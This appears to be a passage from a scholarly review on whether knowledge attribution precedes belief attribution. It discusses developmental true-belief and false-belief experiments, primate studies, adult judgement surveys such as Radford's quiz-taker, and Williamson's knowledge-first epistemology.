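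Children join in pretend play before they can answer questions about who knows what, so if prelief is an early form of belief, they may attribute belief before knowledge after all. But prelief does not seem to help them predict what someone with a false belief will do. Three-year-olds who can follow a game with a banana still say that Sally will look in the box. Early pretence also may not involve much thought about minds. Angeline Lillard, whom Sobel cites, told children about a troll who hops like a rabbit but has never heard of rabbits. Many four-year-olds said he was pretending to be one, so they seem to have judged by what he did rather than by what was in his mind. And if the experiments with six-month-olds are right, infants track what others know long before they start to pretend.

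In *Actual knowledge* (2021), their reply to commentators, Phillips and colleagues argue that representing someone as knowing something means representing her mind as related to the actual world, and that this distinguishes knowledge from belief. Children's early understanding of pretence is consistent with this view, since a pretend telephone is not part of the actual world and nobody can know that it is there. But that early understanding limits how Phillips and colleagues can explain why children understand false belief late. If two-year-olds understand someone who acts on a situation that is not real, they can already relate people to more than the actual world, so their trouble with the Sally task must have some further cause.

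## True beliefs that fall short of knowledge

If someone takes the banana out of the left-hand box and puts it back while the woman is away, her belief that it is there is true only by luck. On Phillips and colleagues' view, she no longer knows where the banana is. An observer who attributes beliefs should still expect her to go to the left-hand box, while one who can attribute only knowledge should have no expectation about where she will go.

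Predicting what an agent will do when it is right by luck is a sharper test than predicting from a false belief, because the correct prediction agrees with the facts. A child's own view of where the object is cannot mislead her, as it may in the Sally task. But she can also succeed by relying on that view, so success shows very little. It would be more informative to find a child or animal that predicts correctly when the agent has seen everything but not when the agent is right by luck.

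### The chocolate that goes back in the cupboard

Fabricius, Boyer and colleagues (2010), in *True or False*, looked for this failure in three studies with 188 children. Hedger and Fabricius (2011), in *True Belief Belies False Belief*, describe the tasks. In one, a boy, Maxi, watches his mother put his chocolate in the red cupboard and then goes out. She takes it out, thinks about moving it to the green cupboard, but puts it back. In another, the experimenter shows the child a bag of M&M's with a pencil inside, swaps the pencil for real M&M's, and asks what Elmo, who has not looked in the bag, will think it contains.

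Children aged three and a half did well on both tasks. Four-and-a-half-year-olds did worse, often saying that Maxi would go to the empty cupboard or that Elmo would expect a pencil. At five and a half, children still had trouble with the bag task but seemed to have recovered on the Maxi story. The researchers attributed this apparent recovery to their control questions, which mentioned the right cupboard twice as often as the wrong one. Six-and-a-half-year-olds did well again.

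The researchers also estimated how many children reasoned about beliefs at all, by comparing each child's answers on true-belief and false-belief tasks or by asking children to justify their answers. The averages were 10% at three and a half, 29% at four and a half, 44% at five and a half and 64% at six and a half. These are lower than the pass rates because a child can answer the Maxi task correctly just by knowing where the chocolate is. In the third study, a quarter of the five-and-a-half-year-olds passed a false-belief task but failed a true-belief one, while 58% passed both.

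Phillips and colleagues take the Maxi result as evidence that young children attribute knowledge and not just true belief. But the same researchers found errors where luck played no part. In their second study, Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate to the green cupboard before he leaves, and nobody touches it afterwards. Only 65% of five-and-a-half-year-olds answered correctly, the same as for the bag of M&M's. Yet Maxi still knows where his chocolate is after he leaves the room.

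### When the agent plainly knows

Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017), in *Children's difficulty with true belief tasks*, removed even that doubt. In one version of their task, a character sees an object go into a box, leaves, comes back, and then watches the experimenter move it to a second box. The experimenter asks where the character will look for it. In a study of 171 people, children aged four, five and six did worse than chance on true-belief questions. The youngest three-year-olds and the ten-year-olds did better than chance, eight-year-olds did no better than chance, and adults made no mistakes. On false-belief questions, children did better than chance from the age of four. Three- and six-year-olds who got one kind of question right tended to get the other wrong.

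The errors disappeared in a further study of 101 children, which added a character with a false belief. An ape and a horse watch a ball go into a box. The ape leaves, the horse sees the ball move to another box, and then the horse leaves. When both return, the experimenter asks where each thinks the ball is. Four-year-olds were right about the animal that had seen the move on about 70% of trials, and six-year-olds on more than 80%.

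Phillips and colleagues cite this paper as showing that children have no difficulty once the agent has genuine knowledge. But in the earlier studies, the agent's knowledge was just as genuine and the children still got it wrong. Adding a second character led them to succeed in the later study.

The idea that these children attribute only knowledge has another problem. The table shows how a child should answer under each way of reasoning.

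| What the child goes by | Maxi is mistaken | Maxi is right by luck | Maxi saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chocolate really is | Wrong | Right | Right |
| What Maxi knows, and nothing else | Guesses | Guesses | Right |
| What Maxi believes | Right | Right | Right |
| "Did not see, so will be wrong" | Right | Wrong | Right, unless leaving the room counts as not seeing |

Many four- and five-year-olds are right about the mistaken agent and wrong about the other two. A child who attributed only knowledge would have to guess about both a mistaken Maxi and a lucky one, but these children do not seem to be guessing. In Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy's first study, with 23 children, most were either right on both trials of a task or wrong on both.

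### "Did not see, so will be wrong"

Fabricius and his colleagues explain the pattern with two rules, which they call perceptual access reasoning. The first is that people know what they see and do not know what they do not see. The second is that people who know get things right and people who do not know get them wrong. A child using these rules passes the usual false-belief task by elimination. Maxi did not see the chocolate move, so the child expects him to get it wrong and look in the one cupboard that does not hold the chocolate.

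On this account, children do not expect a person's knowledge to carry over from one situation to the next. When Maxi comes back into the kitchen, they treat it as a new situation, in which he cannot see the chocolate and so does not know where it is. This explains why they expect him to fail even if he watched the last move. It would also mean that four-year-olds attribute something like knowledge before they attribute belief, as Phillips and colleagues hold, but only a very limited kind that is lost when the person leaves and comes back.

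If children pass by elimination, a third option should confuse them, because there are then two ways to be wrong. Fabricius and Khalil tested more than 150 five- and six-year-olds with three options, and many who passed the standard tasks chose the irrelevant one. Perner and Horn got the opposite result with a simpler procedure, but Fabricius and a colleague then failed to replicate their finding. Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, report that small changes in procedure made large differences to results on three-option tasks. They had predicted this, but such sensitivity makes any single result from these tasks hard to rely on.

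They also found that children did not distinguish agents with false beliefs from agents with no beliefs. That is better evidence for the rules, because a child who attributes beliefs should treat the two differently. They acknowledge that some of their tests used small samples and that the results of individual studies may have other explanations.

Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy's first two studies are hard for this account to explain. Their character leaves before the important move and returns in time to watch it, so the rules predict that children will correctly say where she will look. One could add a rule that any absence makes children think she will fail, but Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy reasonably call this ad hoc. If most children reason about beliefs soon after six, it is also odd that eight-year-olds still guess where someone will look for an object she has just watched being moved.

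### A question with no point

Perhaps the older children fail because the question is strange. The experimenter, the child and the character have all just watched the object move, yet the experimenter asks where the character will look for it. People seldom ask what someone thinks unless that person might be mistaken. A child who has begun to notice this may decide that she has missed something and that the obvious answer must be wrong. A three-year-old takes the question literally and gets it right. By about ten, children understand that adults sometimes ask pointless questions, so they can accept the obvious answer.

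This would explain why children begin to fail true-belief questions at about the age when they pass false-belief ones, since working out why someone is asking also requires thinking about minds. It would also explain why adding a second character, who is mistaken, helps even though she makes the story longer and harder to remember. *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart and Older Children Look so Dumb* (Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür, 2020) reports seven experiments with four- to seven-year-olds in which some changes of this kind removed the difficulty. For example, children did well on a version without words, and when the experimenter said she was about to ask "a baby question".

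Fabricius and his colleagues had tested several such explanations in 2010 and found no support for them. The pragmatic explanation also fits the original Maxi story less well than it fits the later ones. In the original, Maxi has been away and his mother has nearly moved his chocolate, so there is some reason to ask where he will look.

Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested the two explanations against each other with 165 children aged four to seven. They call the failure of children in this age range well established, citing Huemer and colleagues among others. In their cartoons, a cat watches a flower move from one box to another. Half the children also saw a cow that missed the move, which gave the experimenter a reason to ask where the cat would look. Separately, the researchers varied the features that should trigger the perceptual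 access rules. For half the children, the cat left after the move and came back, and the experimenter asked where it would look *first* without reminding them that it had seen the move. For the others, the cat stayed, and the experimenter gave the reminder and left out "first".

Among the 117 children who had passed a false-belief task, those who saw the cat alone, with all the triggering features, were right only 20% of the time. Adding the cow or changing the triggering features raised performance above chance. The effect of the triggering features supports Fabricius. But children also did well when the cow was present and the triggering features remained, and they were right about both animals in the same story more often than chance. The two rules cannot produce that result, because neither the cat nor the cow can see the flower after the cat returns, so the rules predict that both will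 go wrong.

Fabricius replied in 2026 that the oldest children accounted for this success. In his reanalysis, seven-and-a-half-year-olds scored 0.90 in the crucial condition, while four-and-a-half-year-olds scored 0.55, which did not differ from chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, object that he included children who had failed the false-belief task. Among those who passed it, every age group answered at least 75% of the true-belief questions correctly. Rakoczy and Schidelko are right to exclude the children who failed, because a child using the perceptual access rules would have passed. But the 165 children were spread evenly over four conditions and four years of age, so only about ten four-year-olds can have been in the crucial condition, and some of them had failed the false-belief task.

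The study with the ape and the horse had a larger sample of 41 four-year-olds. They were right about both animals on nearly 70% of the trials in which the ball moved, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. However, the experimenter had first asked them who was present when the ball moved. Fabricius could argue that this question reminded the children of what had happened and stopped them from treating the horse's return as a new situation.

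The pragmatic explanation seems better on balance, at least for agents who plainly know. Rakoczy and Schidelko allow that children might have the concept of belief and still sometimes fall back on the perceptual access rules, which would fit the finding that both factors matter. Neither experiment with two characters included a lucky believer, because the informed character had always watched the move. An experiment in which the horse was right only by luck and the ape was still mistaken would show whether luck itself gives children trouble once the question makes sense.

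### Two kinds of "knowledge"

Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, accept that children attribute some form of knowledge before they attribute belief, but doubt that it is the form adults have in mind. The early form tracks what someone has or has not witnessed. They credit it with every feature of knowledge that Phillips and colleagues list except being more than true belief.

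Rakoczy and Proft think the early kind of knowledge attribution lacks sensitivity to how a person thinks of a thing. If Eve sees Clark Kent go into a house, she knows that Clark Kent is in the house, but she knows that Superman is there only if she knows that they are the same man. Philosophers call this feature of knowledge aspectuality, and belief has it too. Rakoczy and Proft argue that children grasp aspectuality at about four, together with false belief, so attributing knowledge in the full sense does not come before attributing belief.

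Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy's studies provide some support. Some of their tasks used an object with two identities, such as a pen that is also a rattle. It goes into one box as a pen, and the experimenter then moves it to another box, hidden in her hands, so that the character only hears a rattle. A character who does not know that the rattle is the pen should look for the pen in the first box. Children found these false-belief questions about as hard as ordinary ones and started to pass them at about the same age.

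The proposal also makes predictions about adults, who judge what someone knows faster than what someone thinks. If they are faster because they attribute the early kind of knowledge, they should lose this advantage on questions like the one about Superman. Under time pressure, they should also confuse "Eve knows that Clark Kent is in the house" with "Eve knows that Superman is in the house". Phillips and colleagues assume a single capacity to attribute knowledge, so they have no obvious reason to expect either result.

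### Children's errors and primates' errors

Phillips and colleagues treat the Maxi result and the experiments in which food leaves its container and returns as the same kind of evidence. Hedger and Fabricius also look for a single cause, but they suggest that chimpanzees use a simpler form of the perceptual access rules, with no notion of knowledge. Under these rules, anyone who has not seen the food in its present situation will fail to get it. In the competition with three buckets, chimpanzees gambled on the good food 60% of the time both when the competitor was mistaken and when the experimenter had only lifted the food and put it back, but less than 45% of the time when the competitor had seen everything.

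These figures fit the rule, but they fit equally well with the chimpanzees making no prediction about where their competitor would go. A competitor choosing at random among three buckets would miss the food two times in three, so gambling could be sensible even without a prediction.

The macaque results count against the rule. If the monkeys had expected the man to be wrong after the fruit left its box and returned, they should have looked longer at a correct reach than at a wrong one, but they did not. Their failure to predict his reach was not triggered by his losing sight of the scene either, since they still expected him to succeed when only the box had moved. Children, by contrast, go wrong when Maxi has merely gone out, and they confidently predict that he will go to the wrong cupboard rather than having no expectation.

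An odd question cannot explain the monkeys' behavior, because nobody asks them questions, so the two failures probably have different causes. The children's errors are weak evidence that they deny that people who are right by luck know, since they make the same errors about people who do know. The macaques distinguish an agent who saw everything from one who missed the fruit's return trip, as Phillips and colleagues' argument requires. But their reaction to unseen changes of shape suggests that they may be tracking whether the object has changed rather than whether the agent is right by luck.

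Infants could help settle the matter because they can be tested without being asked a question. Hedger and Fabricius point out that in most infant experiments, the agent with a true belief sees every move of the object, so an infant could pass by expecting failure only from agents who have missed something. One finding counts against such a rule. Eighteen-month-olds were not surprised when an agent correctly chose which of two identical containers held the toy she wanted, even though she had no way of knowing. Hedger and Fabricius reply that the infants may have forgotten which container it was. A better test would have someone take the toy out and put it back while the agent is away, then measure whether infants are surprised when she finds it.

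## Whether knowing requires believing: adult judgements and philosophers' cases

Adults can attribute both knowledge and belief, so researchers can ask them about each and compare their responses. If people decide what someone knows by first deciding what she believes, they should take at least as long to judge what she knows as to judge what she believes. Such comparisons do not settle whether anyone can know something without believing it. Most philosophers think nobody can, but many people outside philosophy say of particular cases that someone knows something she doesn't believe.

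### Timing the two judgements

In *Evidence for evaluations of knowledge prior to belief*, Phillips, Knobe and colleagues (2018) timed about 700 people as they judged sentences about short stories. In one story, Mira points her telescope at a bright dot, which is Neptune. Some participants read that she had followed her astronomy books and was right about what she was seeing. Others read that she had ignored the books and picked the dot at random, or that she had misread them and expected to see Mercury. Each participant then decided as quickly as possible whether a sentence was true, either "Mira knows she is looking at Neptune" or "Mira thinks she is looking at Neptune".

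Correct answers took 2.51 seconds on average for "knows" and 2.59 seconds for "thinks". The difference is small, but if people worked out belief first, they should have been faster on "thinks". The difference was statistically significant when the character was right and when she had no idea, but not when she was mistaken. Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers have to think about a mistaken character's beliefs just to follow the story, which helps them answer the question about what she thinks more quickly.

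The wording could also explain the gap. It is odd to say that Mira thinks she is looking at Neptune when she plainly knows it, and odd sentences may take longer to judge. The researchers asked another 537 people how natural each sentence sounded. When they adjusted for these ratings, the advantage for "knows" disappeared in the stories where the character was right but remained in the others.

In those other stories both sentences are false, so the remaining evidence is that people *deny* knowledge faster than they deny belief. This is less of a problem for the view that attributing knowledge involves attributing belief. If knowledge has several conditions, people can deny it as soon as they see that one isn't met. Mira ignored her books and has no good reason to think the dot is Neptune, so a reader can reject "Mira knows" without deciding whether she has made a guess. The result counts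 against the idea that people always work out belief first, but they could still check for belief, among other things, before they *grant* knowledge.

Word frequency does not explain the gap. In English, "know that" is about one and a half times as common as "think that". In French, "penser que" (think that) is about one and a half times as common as "savoir que" (know that), yet French speakers were also faster to judge what someone knows than what they think. But English and French are a narrow basis for a claim about human minds in general. In a commentary on the 2020 review *Knowledge before belief*, Bender and Gatewood argue that culture and language shape how people relate knowledge to belief.

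### Which judgements go together

John Turri and Wesley Buckwalter looked for a link between judgements about knowledge and belief in people's answers rather than their response times. As Phillips and colleagues report in the 2020 review, participants read simple stories and judged whether the character knew something, whether it was true, whether the character thought it was true, whether the character had good evidence for it, and whether the character should base a decision on it. Turri and Buckwalter used multiple regression to estimate how well each of the other answers predicted the judgement about knowledge when the rest were held fixed. The best predictors were judgements about whether the thing was true and whether the character should act on it. Judgements about belief did not predict judgements about knowledge.

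A regression can miss the effect of a factor that works through another one. People might think a character should act on some information partly because she believes it, and then judge that she knows it because she should act on it. Belief would then matter, but controlling for the judgement about action would hide its effect. Turri and his colleagues also used a causal search algorithm, which looks for the pattern of causes that best fits a set of correlations. In the best-fitting pattern, judgements about belief did not cause judgements about knowledge. This is better evidence than the regression, but it still comes from correlations between people's final answers, not from observing how they reached them.

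In another study, Turri asked people to predict what a character would do. In one scenario, she was following someone and either could or could not see where that person had turned off. Participants' predictions were more closely related to what they said the character knew than to what they said she believed. This is surprising if people predict behaviour mainly from beliefs and desires, as many cognitive scientists suppose.

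Nagel (2020), in *The distinctive character of knowledge*, raises a difficulty for any such comparison. If everyone who knows something also has a true belief about it, it is hard to explain why people would attribute an action to the knowledge rather than the belief. A pursuer who knows which way someone went also believes it, and either state would lead her to take the same street.

### Automatic judgements and autism

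If attributing knowledge is a basic capacity, adults might do it even when they have no reason to. Dana Samson and colleagues (2010) tested this with pictures of a room that had dots on two opposite walls and an avatar facing one of them. Participants had to say how many dots they themselves could see. They made more mistakes when the avatar could see a different number, as if they could not help registering what it saw.

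However, an avatar that faces one wall may draw attention to that wall just as an arrow would. Some later experiments support this explanation and others count against it. The task also concerns what the avatar sees at that moment, which falls well short of knowledge. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has tested whether automatic judgements have any of the four features they use to identify knowledge.

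They find little evidence that adults automatically represent beliefs, particularly since the best-known result, from Ágnes Kovács and colleagues, did not hold up. Attributing false beliefs also seems to take effort. James Dungan and Rebecca Saxe (2012) had people do a distracting task while watching films of someone looking for an object. Participants made systematic errors in predicting where a mistaken person would look, but not where an informed one would. But this comparison has the weakness that Dennett, Bennett and Harman pointed out in 1978, because a distracted viewer can predict where the informed person will look just by remembering where the object is.

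The evidence from autism has a similar problem. Autistic people often do as well as others at judging whether someone can see something or has access to some information, but they often do less well when the other person's perspective contradicts their own. Phillips and colleagues argue that if attributing knowledge depended on attributing belief, difficulty with belief should bring equal difficulty with knowledge. But the harder tasks also require people to set aside their own view, which might be what causes the difficulty. Young autistic children also have some difficulty with inferences about knowledge, though less than with belief in direct comparisons.

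Together, these findings make it unlikely that adults always work out what someone believes before deciding what she knows. The response times are the most direct evidence, but they are weakest for the judgement that matters most, which is that someone does know something.

### Radford's quiz-taker

None of this tests the entailment thesis, the claim that, necessarily, whoever knows something also believes it. Nearly all epistemologists accept it, including Timothy Williamson, who denies that knowledge should be analysed in terms of belief. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) write in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* that epistemologists rarely argue for the thesis, but treat it as obvious and say that nobody has produced a convincing counterexample.

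The best-known proposed example of knowledge without belief comes from Colin Radford (1966). Jean is sure he knows no English history. When someone quizzes him, he gives many of the dates correctly, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth, although he feels he is guessing. His success surprises him, and he concludes that he must know some English history after all. Radford thought Jean had known the date without believing it.

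Some critics answered that if Jean did not believe it, he did not know it either. David Armstrong thought the case was too unclear to test a theory. He wanted philosophers to build their theories on clearer examples and then see what those theories implied about Jean. Radford suspected that philosophers resisted the case because they had learned the standard definition of knowledge from too narrow a range of examples. If so, people without that training should be more willing to agree with him.

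Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also reply that an unclear case can be useful evidence. Suppose two theories agree about every clear case, but only one predicts cases in which someone clearly knows something and it is doubtful whether they believe it. Finding such cases would favour that theory.

### Asking people outside philosophy

To test Radford's suspicion, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel offered passers-by at the University of Wisconsin a candy bar for filling in a questionnaire. Each person read one story and answered one question, either whether the character knew something or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

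| Story | Knows | Believes |
|---|---|---|
| Kate has studied the date of Elizabeth's death, panics in the exam, and writes "1603" as a guess | 87% | 37% |
| Jamie has just watched a film about creatures that hatch in taps, and shouts when a friend turns one on; does she know that only water will come out? | 83% | 30% |
| Juliet has good evidence that student athletes are as capable as her other students, and says so, but treats them as less intelligent | 63% | 23% |
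| Ben has read that a bridge is closed, but drives towards it absent-mindedly | 67% | 50% |
| Tim has ample evidence that his wife is having an affair, but insists that she is faithful | 87% | 67% |

Overall, 77% attributed knowledge and 41% attributed belief. The difference was significant for Kate, Jamie and Juliet individually, but not for Ben or Tim. People do not seem to avoid "believes" just because the stronger word "knows" fits, the way they avoid saying that some of the guests left when all of them did. Nearly everyone was willing to say that a man who watches a tree fall in his garden believes that it fell. When Kate wrote the wrong year, 27% said she believed her answer, not very different from the 37% who said so when she was right.

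One result fits less well. When asked whether Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77% said yes, almost as many as said that she knew. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suspect that some people took "thought" to mean "guessed". In an independent replication, only 50% said yes to this question, and the other results were much the same. For Ben, Jamie and Juliet, people gave similar answers whether the question used "thinks" or "believes".

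Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the pattern with Gilbert Ryle's idea that knowing is a capacity to get something right and believing is a tendency to act and think in certain ways. Someone can be able to juggle six balls and still drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Juliet has the information about her athletes and could act on it, but she usually doesn't. They think people like her may be somewhere between believing and not believing, so they do not insist that she lacks the belief altogether. They aim to show that the entailment thesis is not obvious enough for philosophers to leave undefended, and they do not claim that a survey can settle a philosophical question.

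### Beliefs that are out of reach

Rose and Schaffer (2013), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, first strengthened the challenge. In the original survey nobody answered both questions, so it could not show that any one person thought Kate knew without believing. Rose and Schaffer asked each participant both questions, and just over half said that she knew the date and did not believe it.

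They then argued that these people had the wrong kind of belief in mind. An occurrent belief is a thought that someone consciously endorses at the time, while a dispositional belief is information available for the person to endorse. Knowledge cannot require occurrent belief, because a sleeping adult still knows that 7 + 5 = 12. Kate has the date stored in memory, and the stored information presumably guides her pen. Panic stops her from recalling it properly, just as careful packing stops a fragile glass from breaking when hit. The glass is still fragile, and on Rose and Schaffer's view Kate still believes that Elizabeth died in 1603.

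To test whether ordinary speakers would agree, they asked whether Kate still believed it, and explained that believing it here meant only having the date stored in memory, whether or not she could recall it during the exam. Now 61% said she both knew and believed it. But this wording nearly guarantees that result, because anyone who thinks Kate knows the date will agree that she has the information.

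Another version avoids the problem. Rose and Schaffer gave Kate a classmate, Dave, who had studied just as hard and was asleep during the exam. They first asked whether Dave believed that Elizabeth died in 1603, and 83% said he did. They then asked about Kate, using the ordinary word "believe" with no explanation. The most common answer, at 47%, was now that she both knew and believed it. Of those who said that Kate knew, about 70% said that she believed it too. So people readily credit her with a belief once they have been thinking of beliefs as something a person can have while asleep. Across these experiments, about 20% still attributed knowledge without belief, which Rose and Schaffer suspect is mostly noise.

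Juliet's case is harder to explain in this way, because nothing temporary is blocking her belief. Rose and Schaffer suggest that people's disapproval of her prejudice affects their answers. They replaced her with an absent-minded professor who thinks, on reflection, that it is Saturday, but behaves as if it were Wednesday. Answers varied widely, and the most common one (37%) was that he neither knew nor believed that it was Saturday. However, the stories differ in more than moral content, because the professor's conflict may be brief, whereas Juliet's is a lasting feature of her character.

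### A dog, a student and God

Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2013), in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)*, looked for cases that dispositional belief could not explain away. Their stories featured a human student, a cash register, a border collie called Cassie, and God. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015) describe the main results in *Belief through Thick and Thin*.

Cassie is a dog who can answer simple sums by barking the right number of times. When Murray and colleagues asked the same people whether she knows that 2 + 2 = 4 and whether she believes it, 28% said she knows it but does not believe it. In a separate comparison between groups, 73% said God believes that 2 + 2 = 4. The share who said God knows it did not differ significantly from the 94% that Buckwalter and colleagues later found among religious people.

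The most striking result came from a case about Karen, a physics student whose parents taught her that the earth is at the centre of the universe. She still accepts this, but in her exam she marks "the earth revolves around the sun" as true. Of the participants, 46% said that she knows that the earth revolves around the sun but does not believe it. Karen's belief is not being blocked by panic, and Cassie is free to use her arithmetic.

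Murray and colleagues propose that belief, unlike knowledge, requires mental assent, perhaps a feeling of conviction. Karen has the information but does not assent to it. People may doubt that a dog can assent to anything, which explains Cassie's case better than Ryle's distinction between capacity and tendency does, since she reliably barks four times when asked and so has both. The proposal fits God's case less well, because it is not clear why God would not assent to a truth of arithmetic. People may instead avoid saying that God believes things because "believes" suggests the possibility of being wrong.

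It is also doubtful that Karen *knows*. An atheist can know every answer in a catechism without knowing that God exists. Karen may likewise know which answer her teacher will mark as correct, and participants may have meant this when they said that she knew.

### Thin and thick belief

Buckwalter and colleagues accept that people say Karen doesn't believe what she wrote, but they think "believe" has two senses. Someone has a thin belief when they represent something as true and store it as information. A thick belief is a thin belief with something added, such as feeling, open endorsement, or commitment in action. They imagine a politician who can explain in detail why aid to the poor matters but does nothing to support an aid bill on the day of the vote. He has the thin belief that the bill is important but seems to lack the thick one.

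They predicted that people would attribute belief more often if the story gave the character a thick belief, or if the question asked only about a thin one. They thickened Karen's belief by having her tell friends that she could not deny the evidence from her class, and Cassie's by having her bark the right answers to help other dogs who could not do the sums. For thin belief, they kept the original stories and asked whether the character thought so "at least on some level".

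| | Karen | Cassie |
|---|---|---|
| Believes (original story) | 11% | 48% |
| Believes (story with endorsement added) | 61% | 66% |
| Thinks so at least on some level (original story) | 66% | 70% |
| Knows but does not believe (original story) | 37% | 16% |
| Knows but does not think so on any level (original story) | 12% | 8% |

For God, the last figure was 7%. Buckwalter and colleagues compare these remainders with the 10 to 20% of people in earlier studies who said that someone knew something false. Few philosophers would give up the claim that knowledge requires truth because of such answers, so the researchers think the thin version of the entailment thesis is about as secure as that claim.

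The effect of adding Karen's endorsement to the story is weak support for the distinction. In the original story she thinks the earth does not revolve around the sun, and in the new one she tells her friends she cannot deny that it does, so even someone with only one notion of belief would expect more people to say she believes the earth revolves around the sun. The question about thin belief is more informative because it leaves the story unchanged.

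The phrase "at least on some level" might make people agree to almost anything, so Buckwalter and colleagues tested this with a story about a student who had done no work and picked the right answer at random. Only 28% of participants said that he thought on some level that his answer was correct. When the researchers also added the phrase to the question about knowledge in Karen's story, only 8% said that she knew without thinking so.

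Their question also replaced "believe" with "think". Davoodi and Lombrozo (2022) report that English-speaking adults in the United States tend to say "think" about scientific claims and "believe" about religious ones. Karen's story contrasts what she learned in a science class with what she has always accepted from her parents, so the change of word might matter more there than in other cases. Still, the tendency to use "believe" for matters of faith fits the idea that the word often implies commitment.

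### What knowledge still requires

Buckwalter and colleagues also offer two arguments for the thin entailment thesis that do not depend on surveys. One is that knowing something is itself a way of taking it to be true, which is all that thin belief requires. This seems right, but it reduces the thesis to little more than the claim that knowing a fact requires registering it.

Their other argument starts from how people challenge a speaker's right to assert something: "That isn't true", "You don't know that" and "You don't believe that". The simplest explanation, they say, is that people should assert only what they know, and that knowing requires both truth and belief. But "You don't believe that" is usually an accusation of insincerity, whereas "You don't know that" is an accusation of speaking without adequate grounds. These may be separate faults, in which case the argument shows little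 about knowledge.

The two sides differ mainly over whether to call Kate's and Ben's states "belief". Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel say that knowledge seems to require only that information is stored somewhere and available to guide action. This is nearly thin belief, at least if the person stores the information as true. Both sides can agree that Kate has the date in memory, that Ben has stored the news about the bridge, and that neither uses the information in all the ways a fully committed believer would.

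Karen is a harder case, since she rejects the claim she is said to know. If she has stored two conflicting claims as true, she has a thin belief that the earth revolves around the sun as well as the belief she got from her parents. If she has stored only the fact that "true" is the answer her teacher wants, she lacks the thin belief, but she also does not know that the earth revolves around the sun. Either way, she is not a counterexample to the thin thesis. Still, the cases make it plausible that people can know things without thick belief. Juliet is perhaps the best example, because she has good evidence about her athletes and sincerely accepts it, but does not treat them accordingly.

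This affects how to read Phillips and colleagues' 2020 review, which cites Kate as a reason to doubt that people attribute knowledge only where they would also attribute belief. Buckwalter and Turri, who co-wrote the review, had already argued that such answers concern thick belief. The review allows that knowledge may entail some minimal form of belief, but finds no evidence that people consistently rely on even this form when they judge what someone knows.

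Passing a false-belief task requires attributing only thin belief. The woman who leaves the room has stored "the banana is in the left-hand box" as true, which is enough to make her go back to that box. An ape or a child that fails because it cannot attribute this belief to her therefore lacks even the thin notion of belief, not just an understanding of conviction or commitment.

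## Whether knowledge or belief is more fundamental: the dispute in epistemology

Even if monkeys and toddlers attribute knowledge before belief, knowledge itself might still be a kind of belief. Philosophers were debating this long before anyone cited these experiments. On the belief-first view, to know something is to believe it and meet further conditions, such as being right and having good grounds. On the knowledge-first view, knowledge can't be broken down into belief plus other conditions, and we should explain belief in terms of knowledge.

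### The search for an analysis

If the belief-first view is right, knowledge is only partly mental. Nagel (2011), in *Knowledge as a mental state*, compares knowledge on this view to deliberate homicide, which requires both an intention to kill and a death.

The view that belief is more fundamental than knowledge owes much of its appeal to the way philosophers explain action. Nagel imagines Janet, who put her phone in her handbag a few moments ago and now wants to make a call. In one version, the phone is still there and she knows it. In the other, a pickpocket has taken it, so she only believes it is there. Janet reaches into the bag in both versions. Her belief explains why she does so each time, so it seems unnecessary to give two different explanations.

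If knowledge is belief plus other things, philosophers should be able to say what the other things are. Since Gettier showed in 1963 that truth and justification are not enough, they have proposed one condition after another. Alvin Goldman, for example, suggested that the fact must cause the belief. But a man driving through a region full of fake barns may happen to look at the only real one. The barn causes his belief that he is looking at a barn, yet many philosophers deny that he knows it. It is also unclear how facts about numbers could cause beliefs. Other proposals avoid counterexamples by requiring something like competence, which is hard to explain without mentioning knowledge.

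Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, calls the search for an analysis of knowledge a "degenerating research programme". Each analysis is more complicated than the last and is refuted by a more complicated counterexample, as one would expect if there were no analysis to find. Even if a definition survived, it would be hard to see why people care so much about knowing things if knowing meant meeting a long list of ad hoc conditions.

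He also thinks the search rests on a fallacy. Knowing requires truth, and perhaps belief, but it doesn't follow that adding some further condition to these would define knowledge. Everything red is coloured, for example, but nobody can say what, other than redness itself, to add to being coloured to get being red.

The failure to define knowledge is a good reason to stop expecting a definition, but a weak reason to think knowledge is more fundamental than belief. Philosophers have also failed to define causing and meaning, and Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, accepts that too many things are unanalysable for that alone to make knowledge primary. Knowledge could also depend on belief without a formula connecting them, just as a heap of sand consists of grains although nobody can say exactly which arrangements of grains are heaps.

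The belief-first view is also less traditional than it looks. Williamson calls it a legend that philosophers from Plato to Gettier took knowledge to be justified true belief. *Knowledge before belief in the history of philosophy* (2021) argues that Western philosophers had theories of knowledge long before they had theories of belief. In 1990, Williamson suggested to Jonathan Bennett that first explaining why people cannot know things at will might make it easier to explain why they cannot believe things at will. Bennett, who had urged psychologists in 1978 to test for belief, replied that he had never used the concept of knowledge in his philosophical career and advised Williamson to avoid it too.

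### Knowledge as the most general factive state

Williamson's positive proposal begins with factive states, which a person can be in only towards truths. You can see that it is raining only if it is raining, and remember that it rained only if it did. He holds that all such states are ways of knowing, as red and green are ways of being coloured, and that knowing is the most general of them. This account is meant to explain why knowledge matters, which is that it is the most general state whose nature includes a match between mind and world. He does not offer it as a definition, since someone can think that John knows it is raining without having the idea of a "most general factive state".

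Believing truly also guarantees truth, but Williamson denies that it is a mental state, because it just combines a mental state with a fact about the world. Knowing entails believing truly, which entails believing, but he argues that the middle condition need not be mental just because the other two are. For comparison, every equilateral triangle has sides that look equal to the naked eye, and everything with three sides that look equal is a triangle. Being equilateral and being a triangle are geometrical properties, but having sides that look equal is not, because it depends on human eyesight.

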